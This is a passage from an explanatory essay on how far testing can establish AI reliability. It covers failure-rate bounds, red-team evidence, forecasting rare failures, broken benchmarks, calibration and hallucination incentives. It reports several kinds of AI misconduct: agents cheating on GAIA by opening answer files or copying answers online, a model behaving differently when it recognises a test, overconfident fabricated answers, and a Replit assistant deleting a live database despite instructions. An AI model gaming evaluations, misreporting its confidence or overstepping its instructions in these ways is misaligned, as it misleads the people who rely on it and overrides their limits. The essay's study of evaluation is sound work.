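| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | 0.03% |

Running the same 500 tests again would not help, because they still wouldn't include the case that fails.

Many safety benchmarks are about this size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 items. A clean run on AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, leaves an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about one in 174.

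A clean run of 520 tests is good evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model misbehaves on 1% of requests or on 0.5%. The clean run cuts the odds of the higher rate, relative to the lower one, by a factor of almost 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run cuts those odds by a factor of only 1.3. The developer would expect about five failures in 520 tests at a 1% rate but only about half a failure on average at 0.1%, so a clean run is surprising only in the first case.

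A skilled search for failures can provide more evidence than many random tests. In an illustration by Kaur, a team of testers can make an unsafe model misbehave 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Random testing would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the team could also break 85% of safe models, its failure to break this one would be very little evidence of safety.

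Developers can measure how often a testing team finds flaws by planting one in a model and asking the team to find it, as Anthropic did with its auditors. According to Kaur, almost no laboratory reports this rate. Even a search of a hundred prompts counts as a single trial, because the testers choose each prompt based on the last reply.

### Do the tests resemble real use?

The rule of three applies only to cases that come from the same mix as the tests. If the mix differs, a clean record sets no limit on failures in use, because every failure could come from a kind of case the tests left out, as happened with KataGo.

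Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 messages that real users sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real messages. A clean run on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about ordinary conversations. The benchmarks may still be good tests of deliberate attacks, which may look quite different from ordinary use.

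Even a representative sample can contain too few cases of the kind that matters. Suppose 1% of messages to a health chatbot include laboratory results. A random sample of 3,000 messages will contain about 30 of them, so a clean record shows only that the failure rate on such messages is unlikely to exceed about 10%. Someone who plans to use the chatbot mainly for laboratory results should go by that figure rather than the 0.1% limit for all messages.

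A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

### Are the trials independent?

Similar tests provide less information than the same number of independent ones. The 128 correct emergency referrals in the ChatGPT Health study would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 2.3% if the tests were independent. But they covered only four conditions, and the chatbot usually failed on a fifth, worsening asthma.

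Statisticians allow for such clusters by dividing the number of tests by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of tests in each cluster and *ρ* is how strongly their results are correlated. If a tester writes 3,000 prompts by filling in 120 templates 25 times each, and the correlation is only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 3,000 prompts are then worth about 880 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. This is an approximation, and testers rarely know *ρ* in advance.

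Developers don't always make clear what they are counting. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. The report counted 4 harmful results among 328 prompts. The testers sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful replies. Readers can't work out how often a user would have received one.

Taking only one reply per prompt can also miss failures, because a prompt that usually produces a bad reply can produce a good one by luck. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with the majority result from 20 replies. The single reply gave the wrong verdict on about 7.5% of prompts.

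### Has the system changed since the test?

A test record applies only to the version tested. For example, a clean record for Claude from July 2025 would have been out of date once the infrastructure faults began that August.

Fixing a fault also changes the system. Littlewood and Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount. To be as confident as before, engineers have to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix. This probably applies even more to language models, since further training to correct one habit can affect unrelated ones, as OpenAI's goblins showed.

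Finding and fixing faults also becomes slower as a program improves, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a command and control system whose expected time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time as engineers fixed more faults. Total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure at the earlier point and 70 times at the later one. They also cite a study of some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

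### Does the grader catch every failure?

If a grader notices only a share *s* of failures, a clean record limits the failures it notices to 3/*n*, and all failures to

3/(*ns*).

A grader that misses half of all failures doubles the upper bound on the failure rate, from 0.1% to 0.2% after 3,000 tests with no recorded failures. If the grader never detects a certain kind of failure, as might happen with a missing crisis banner, then *s*, the share of failures it detects, is zero for that kind, and more tests won't lower the bound.

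### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. American aviation guidance called for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours in civil airliners, though it excluded software faults. Even this strict target would leave a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it with about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

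Littlewood and Strigini asked how much testing it would take to show that software was this reliable. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then watches a program run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 91% chance of running another 100 hours without failure, a 50% chance of running another 1,000 and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. In general, it has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

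The approach is Bayesian. It treats the failure rate as uncertain and updates a prior belief about it. The observer would be 95% sure that the failure rate was below 3/*t*₀, which is the same bound the rule of three gives without using a prior. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that has passed 3,000 tests without a failure has an even chance of handling the next 3,000 cases without one, but only a 0.3% chance of handling the next million.

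An observer with good reasons to trust the program could be more optimistic, so Littlewood and Strigini looked at where such reasons might come from. A team's past success helps less than one might hope. If all *n* of its previous products were reliable enough and the observer knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will also be reliable enough is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%. Having several teams write separate versions of a program improves reliability, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

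Engineers in other fields can also test a design under more stress than it will meet in use. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will probably hold the normal load. Software has no general equivalent, because it fails on particular combinations of events, not just under high load. Difficult questions are a weak stress test for a language model because its abilities are jagged, meaning it can answer a hard question and still fail an easier one.

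Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could show that complex software was extremely reliable until it had been in use for a very long time. They recommended designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on the software being that reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

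Popular chatbots now answer billions of queries a day, so a billion trials may take only hours. This could provide evidence that no laboratory test can match. But a conversation counts as a clean trial only if someone would have noticed a failure, and developers often replace a model within months.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A pass-or-fail test gives the same result for a model that nearly failed as for one that was never at risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, predicts failures that haven't yet occurred from how close a model came to failing.

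They start by estimating each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it will produce a particular bad output. A query may get a safe reply almost every time and a dangerous one once in 10,000 tries. The researchers can either calculate this from the probabilities that the model assigns to specific words or sample many replies and count. They then convert each probability *p* into a score,

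*ψ* = −log(−log *p*),

which rises as *p* rises. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above a given level tends to fall in a straight line as the level rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

In practice, the worst query's probability of producing a bad output rises in a regular pattern as the number of queries grows. Suppose that probability is 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest of 100 queries and 10⁻³ for the riskiest of 1,000. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the pattern continues, it will shrink by a quarter of its current value each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

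| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces the bad output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

A developer could have sent each of the 1,000 test queries once, probably seen no failures, and still had reason to worry about failures in a million queries.

The method can also estimate the chance of at least one failure across all queries, which may be high even if no single query is very risky. For example, if each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output is about 63%.

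Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Claude models from 2024, using queries meant to obtain dangerous chemical or biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. That share was 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores.

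A developer can use these results as a warning that a problem may appear, but not to rule one out. The largest deployments in the experiments were only 1,000 times the size of the test, and the test queries always came from the same source as the deployment queries. The line also depends on ten scores, so an unusual sample can change its slope.

A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), reports that estimates from 30% of a set of queries reliably predicted the worst risks in the other 70%. The set contained 309 queries, each with 25 paraphrases. If paraphrases of the same query appeared in both parts, the test was easier than forecasting what new users will ask.

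The method fails when the test contains no examples of a rare but dangerous kind of query. The ten highest scores then come from ordinary queries, so the line describes only how risk grows among those. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) demonstrated this with a game in which a small model had to keep a password secret. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

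Schwarzer and Niekum had designed that game to make the forecast fail, but the forecast also failed on real messages. They took WildChat messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tried, from very small to medium-sized. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

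They propose training the model itself so that its worst failures follow the line. In their two main experiments, this reduced the forecasts' squared error by factors of 14 and 60. But the training requires examples of the dangerous kind of query, and they tested the result only on kinds that the training had covered. It therefore makes known weaknesses more predictable, but it wouldn't help with a kind of query that nobody has thought of.

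Some events are too rare for deployment simulation to measure well, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also points out, and forecasting is still useful for these. Forecasting works best when risk increases gradually from one query to the next, but a blind spot can be a separate group of cases with no near misses around it.

### When the test is wrong

All these calculations assume that the tests record passes and failures correctly, but several of the best-known AI benchmarks have turned out to contain serious errors.

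SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and automatic tests check whether a model has fixed each one. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found material flaws in at least 59.4% of them (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were so narrow that they could reject a correct solution written in a different way.

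These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that looked suspicious. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, so an honest programmer could lose up to 16 percentage points because of flawed tests. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a model could pass a flawed test by remembering the published solution. A near-perfect score would therefore be a reason for suspicion. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

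OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. OpenAI later audited that one too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement. The company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

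Expert-written questions can also be wrong. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and published a corrected version in June 2026 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). A model that solved one of the faulty problems correctly could have been marked wrong.

A score can also depend heavily on the harness, the software that presents tasks to a model and manages its tools and memory. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles: 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Both scores may be accurate. The standard harness allows a fairer comparison between models, but a customer needs to know how the model performs with the software they will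 use.

Rabanser and colleagues corrected errors in their study of agent reliability, and Princeton's website describes the corrections. Their original formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task on which the runs didn't all agree. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs. The original formula multiplied the variance of those results, 0.16, by 5/4, a standard adjustment for small samples, to get 0.20. It then divided this by 0.16, which the researchers had treated as the largest possible variance at that success rate, and subtracted the result from 1. That gave −0.25, which the program raised to zero. The corrected formula gives 0.36. Four readers independently noticed the mistake.

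The team also found three ways agents could cheat on GAIA, the benchmark of research tasks. An agent could open a file that contained the correct answer, tell from some folder names which benchmark it was taking, or find copies of the answers online. In many cases, an agent had gone straight to one of those copies. Other faults made the agents look worse than they were. For instance, they failed every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet because a piece of software was missing.

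The researchers fixed these problems and added newer models, and their main conclusion about reliability stayed the same. However, they could block only the common websites that host the answers, so an agent might still find a copy elsewhere.

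## Can a system tell its users when it is likely to be wrong?

A system can warn users about some of its errors, but not all. A model can state how confident it is in an answer, or decline to answer when its confidence is low. Some recent models state confidence that roughly matches how often they are right overall, but they are much worse at identifying which answers are wrong. Identifying the wrong answers matters more to users who have time to check only a few.

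### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence. The calibration error is

Σ (*n*_b / *N*) · |*ȳ*_b − *c̄*_b|,

where group *b* contains *n*_b of the *N* answers, *ȳ*_b is the share of them that are right and *c̄*_b is their average confidence. Zero means perfect calibration.

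Discrimination is the ability of confidence scores to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is called AUROC, for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It considers every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ · ties) / all pairs.

A score of 1 means the model was more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one, while 0.5 is no better than chance.

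The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared gap between confidence and result,

(1/*N*) Σ (*c*_i − *y*_i)²,

where *c*_i is the confidence in answer *i*, and *y*_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better.

Suppose three models each answer the same 100 questions and get the same 90 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Errors found by checking the 20 least confident answers |
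|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 | 2 on average |
| B | 95% on 80 answers (76 right), 70% on 20 (14 right) | 0 | 0.72 | 0.080 | 6 |
| C | 99% on the same 80, 90% on the same 20 | 0.072 | 0.72 | 0.089 | 6 |

(For model B, there are 90 × 10 = 900 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 76 × 6 = 456 of them, and 388 are ties, so the AUROC is 650/900.)

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same score, so a user looking for the ten errors can only pick 20 answers at random to check. Model C is overconfident, but its scores direct the user to the same 20 answers as model B's. A and C have nearly the same Brier score, although C is much more useful to someone who can check 20 answers. Calibration still matters for deciding how much to check. A user who accepted every answer scored at 90% or higher would check nothing from model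 C and miss all ten errors.

### How well do agents predict their own failures?

In their study of agent reliability, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task. Each agent could see the full record of its work, and the prompt suggested things to consider, such as whether the agent had run into errors. Researchers can also estimate confidence from a model's internal probabilities or have a second model judge the work. The study used self-ratings because ordinary users of commercial models usually can't see those probabilities, and a second model adds cost and delay.

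Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. On GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. But on the airline tasks of τ-bench, every agent was still severely overconfident. Only the newer Claude models had improved there, and only modestly. Faulty grading can exaggerate this problem, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Removing the airline tasks with known grading errors raised calibration scores.

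Discrimination did not improve as reliably. On GAIA it stagnated, and it was worse in some of the newest models. On τ-bench the reported improvement was general but small. For most models, setting aside the answers an agent was least confident about raised accuracy no more than setting answers aside at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to pick out their failures. The τ-bench results are also noisy, because an agent that solves 80% of 26 tasks fails only about five.

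Princeton's tracker gives AUROC scores from 0.54 to 0.75 for the 15 agents. The most accurate agent, which solved 80.0% of tasks, scored 0.54. If a user picked one of its successes and one of its failures, it would be more confident in the success only slightly more often than not. Another agent solved 74.6% of tasks but scored 0.75. Someone who can check part of an agent's work might reasonably prefer the second one, even though it fails more often. (These scores may depend on how the researchers treated ties. The formula in their paper gives ties no credit, and under that version model B would score only 0.51.)

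A further comparison uses the tracker's Brier column, which subtracts the score from 1 so that higher is better. The most accurate agent scored 0.81. If it had simply reported 80% confidence after every task, it would have scored

1 − (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 0.84.

By the same calculation, only three of the 15 agents did better than they would have by always stating their own average success rate. That rate isn't known until someone tests the agent, but for most of these agents it was a better estimate of the chance of success than the agent's own rating. The ratings could still help a user choose what to check, as model C's do.

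### Why models guess

A model that can't tell whether an answer is right doesn't always say so, even when given the option. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that such errors begin in the first stage of training, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Their proof treats the model as a classifier. The model assigns a probability to every possible statement, so one can call a statement valid if its probability is above some threshold. One can then test this classifier on a mixture of valid statements and random errors. The researchers prove that, roughly,

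share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements the classifier gets wrong,

less two corrections that they expect to be small. In this sense, writing only valid statements is harder than recognising them. Some statements are impossible to sort without having seen the answer, because nothing about a person reveals their birthday. A model that has never seen the date has no way to tell the right one from 364 wrong ones.

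The proof also gives an estimate of how often this happens. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. When many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. Models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear over and over.

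This applies to a model whose probabilities match the patterns in its training text. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be a very poor imitation of that text. Hallucination is therefore not inevitable, as OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* also points out. Developers can use post-training to teach a model to decline to answer.

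Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after post-training because of how they are graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" might still score lower under its scoring guide than a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

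*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but o4-mini still scored slightly higher on accuracy.

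The incentive is real, but it's less clear how much of the guessing it causes. The researchers argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and models, so the scores affect how the finished model behaves. That is plausible, but if post-training penalises answers that sound uncertain, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, models could learn to guess even if benchmarks had no influence.

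### Making "I don't know" worth saying

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how an answer will be scored. The question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

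if it answers. This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one declines to answer, while the other guesses and gets 4 right.

| Confidence target *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Cautious model's score | Bold model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −44 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −260 |

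(The 2025 paper gives the cost at 75% as 2, but the formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

Examiners have long deducted marks for wrong answers, and some AI benchmarks do too. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes. The first is to state the penalty in the question, so that a single model can adjust how readily it answers and do best under every penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer does best under some penalties, and one that usually guesses does best under others. The second change is to add these penalties to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because separate hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards.

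The *Nature* paper tests the incentive with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. This method reduced errors for all four models, but it also reduced right answers, so a developer who adopted it would fall in an accuracy ranking. Kalai and colleagues report that stating the scoring rule makes adopting such a method worthwhile. They also found that GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini on accuracy once the questions stated the rule, presumably because it stopped declining when guesses carried no penalty.

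This is good evidence that the proposed scoring rewards caution. The experiment wasn't designed to test whether developers would build more cautious models if leaderboards adopted this scoring. Asking twice, like any form of repetition, will also miss most systematic errors.

### Do models respond to the stakes?

The proposal depends on models adjusting to the scoring rule they are given. A typical instruction, from *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and -100 for a wrong answer. Under this rule, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

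*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on questions from three benchmarks, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models mostly ignored the penalties when deciding whether to answer. Even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions that they mostly got wrong, they almost never declined. Their stated confidence also hardly changed with the penalty, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

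The researchers then decided for the models whether to answer each question, counting an answer as declined if the model's stated confidence was too low to justify it. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this improved every model's average score. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, Google's Gemini 3 Flash rose from −0.52 to −0.17, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano from −0.69 to just below zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't use it to decide when to answer.

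That is only partly reassuring, because all ten models still scored below zero, which is what a program would score by answering "I don't know" to every question. The models were too confident. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, stated 89% confidence on average, with a calibration error of 0.50. Most of the ten were small or inexpensive models from 2025, so the leading models of 2026 may do better.

Some evidence suggests that a model can respond to a stated confidence threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the confidence of Gemma 27B, one of Google's open models, predicted when it would decline to answer. With no instructions about when to answer, it was equally likely to answer or decline at about 39% confidence. When the researchers gave it a threshold, it adjusted only partially. A rise of one percentage point in its confidence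 offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold. This result may differ from the other study's because the researchers gave Gemma the threshold directly, whereas the models in that study had to work it out from a penalty.

Developers could also train a model to follow any confidence target that a user sets. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, which put a different target in each prompt and rewarded the model according to that target. The model did not follow the targets properly. Its developers thought that varying the target across the whole range had made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy. The 2026 paper covers another training method, so this was still a research problem in October 2026.

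### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The ranking alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model that is 60% sure should answer.

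Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model to convey exactly as much confidence as it has and to admit when it doesn't know something. It also aims more broadly for people's trust in AI to depend on whether that trust is warranted, which is harder to achieve. Model A in the example above meets the first aim by giving 90% confidence for every answer, but this gives users no reason to trust one answer more than another.

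The evidence that models follow OpenAI's ranking is mixed. GPT-5-mini, which often declines to answer on SimpleQA, fits the ranking better than o4-mini, which tends to guess. But GPT-5-mini was also one of the ten models that almost never declined on Humanity's Last Exam, even under heavy penalties. It may be better at recognising when it doesn't know an obscure fact than when it has got an argument wrong.

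Claude's improving calibration is consistent with what Anthropic asks for, but its overconfidence on the airline tasks and Opus 4.7's underconfidence on GAIA are not. When asked what "PGGB" stands for in the *Nature* paper, Claude replied that it most commonly meant an investment fund, and made up the fund's name. ChatGPT and DeepSeek invented other meanings. None of these studies was designed to test compliance with either document, so even the favourable results may have other causes.

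### Errors that come without a warning

A model's own confidence gives no warning of an unknown unknown, which is by definition an error made with high confidence. Better calibration would make such errors rarer among confident answers but wouldn't remove them. A perfectly calibrated model is still wrong in one of every hundred answers it gives with 99% confidence. In a million such answers, that is 10,000 errors, all with the same stated confidence as the right answers.

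Calibration is also an average, so it can hide a blind spot. Of the 80 answers that model B gives with 95% confidence, 76 are right. Suppose 70 of the 80 concern ordinary complaints and are all correct, while the other 10 concern worsening asthma and only 6 are correct. The model is perfectly calibrated over the 80 answers, but 95% confidence is far too high for the asthma answers, of which only 60% are right. A user who relies on the model's confidence to decide what to check will check the 20 answers with 70% confidence and skip the asthma answers.

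The user could discover the problem by sorting the answers by topic and calculating the calibration error for each topic. That requires correct answers from another source, and someone has to think to treat asthma as a separate topic. Even a well-placed warning helps only if users act on it.

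## How much humility do unknown failures justify?

Unknown failures justify more caution than a system's test scores suggest when a mistake would be costly, hard to undo or repeated many times before anyone noticed. For cheap, reversible uses they change very little. The argument for caution has five steps:

1. Deployed systems have repeatedly failed in ways that their developers did not foresee.
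2. The methods for discovering failures miss some of them, at rates that researchers have partly measured.
3. Present systems therefore probably contain failures that nobody has found.
4. Nobody can locate these failures in advance.
5. People should therefore rely on the systems more cautiously than measured accuracy alone suggests.

### Does each step hold?

Plenty of evidence shows that deployed systems fail unexpectedly. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database, an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Replit's assistant had instructions not to delete the database, so someone had foreseen the danger but had not expected the instructions to fail. We can't tell from these examples how often such failures happen.

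The rates at which discovery methods miss failures are less certain than the second step implies. For example, the slice discovery method Domino found 36% of the faults in its tests, but researchers already knew about these faults.

Even so, a search that finds nothing can leave a lot of doubt. Suppose a tester thinks there is an even chance that a system has a certain kind of fault, and searches with a method that would find it 36% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the fault exists falls only from 50% to 39%. If the tester searches for ten independent kinds of fault with these same odds and finds none, the chance that the system has at least one of them is still over 99%.

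There is also a theoretical reason to expect undiscovered errors. Rathkopf (2025) points out in *From Hallucination to Reliability* that generative models produce complex outputs from an enormous range of possibilities. For example, there are about 10¹³⁰ possible chains of 100 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. No training data could determine which outputs are correct across such a range, so a model that goes beyond its data will sometimes be wrong. A chatbot can avoid some of these errors by declining to answer, but it would have to decline very often to avoid them all.

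The fourth step is too strong, because people can sometimes tell roughly where the errors are. Rathkopf's example is AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, and the program sometimes predicts one anyway. But it also gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, and its developers confirmed on proteins outside the training data that low scores identify these shapeless stretches. A language model's stated confidence is usually a much poorer guide to its errors. AlphaFold's developers knew about this kind of error, so its scores may not help with a kind that nobody has noticed.

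The last step is the weakest, because a reliable accuracy figure already includes unknown failures. If testers draw cases at random from real use and grade them correctly, a model that fails on asthma calls will score lower even if nobody notices the pattern. Extra caution makes sense if the tests differ from real use, the sample is small, the grader misses errors, the system has changed, or some errors do far more harm than others. At least one of these is usually true. But a bad test can also make a system look worse than it is, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

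### Arguments from the history of science

Philosophers of science have long debated a similar argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces to the nineteenth century. In 1981, Larry Laudan listed once-successful theories that turned out to be false, such as the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. He estimated that for every successful past theory whose basic entities scientists still believe in, there were six successful ones whose entities they have rejected. On a common reading, he concluded that today's successful theories are probably false too, an argument philosophers call the pessimistic induction.

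Critics object that Laudan's list was not a random sample. When Moti Mizrahi picked 40 theories at random in 2013, only 15% had been abandoned and 72% were still accepted. Lists of AI failures are not random samples either.

Peter Lewis raised another problem in 2001, which is that many successful theories can be false even if success is a good sign of truth. Similarly, many AI systems that pass an informative test can still have serious blind spots. Suppose only one system in 50 is free of them, and all such systems pass a certain test, as do 5% of the others. Only about 29% of the systems that pass will be free of serious blind spots. The test is still informative, since passing raises the chance from 2% to 29%, but most systems that pass have serious blind spots because so few systems are free of them.

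The chapter *Realism* makes the more basic objection that the pessimistic induction discounts the present evidence for a theory without considering it. Similarly, the failures of other chatbots can't settle how far to trust one that has passed thousands of realistic tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry recommends weighing the evidence for a particular theory against the record of science as a whole. For an AI system, that means starting with its own results on the intended use, then asking how often systems with similar results later failed.

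An argument Kyle Stanford published in 2006 is a closer match. He argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternative theories that fitted their evidence equally well, so today's scientists are probably overlooking some too. Testers have a similar problem because they can only test the cases they think of. For example, few people would have thought to check whether a model trained on insecure code expressed Nazi sympathies. One reply to Stanford is that the overlooked theories may resemble the current ones. An overlooked failure may likewise be harmless, as OpenAI's goblins mostly were, so the number of past surprises matters less than how bad they were.

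The argument about AI is also easier to defend than the pessimistic induction because its conclusion is more modest. It concludes only that a system fails on some kinds of case, which can be true even if the system is right nearly all the time.

### Justified belief without understanding

Someone can accept that a system has undiscovered faults and still have good reason to believe its output. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend this view for computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check. They start from process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory, compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, but a reliable machine that made a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow.

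In Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, the process is the simulation. Researchers may believe its results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if they can't follow how it reached them. They need evidence of that reliability, which can come from four sources:

- Verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
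- Robustness analysis, which means checking whether differently built models agree. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, for example, agreed closely on when it would peak, although one had 5 to 10% more of the population infected.
- The past successes and failures of the techniques used.
- Expert knowledge, which is fairly weak evidence on its own.

These sources must themselves be reliable. A high score means little if the answer key is wrong, and agreement between two language models means less if both tend to make the same mistakes. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of justification ends.

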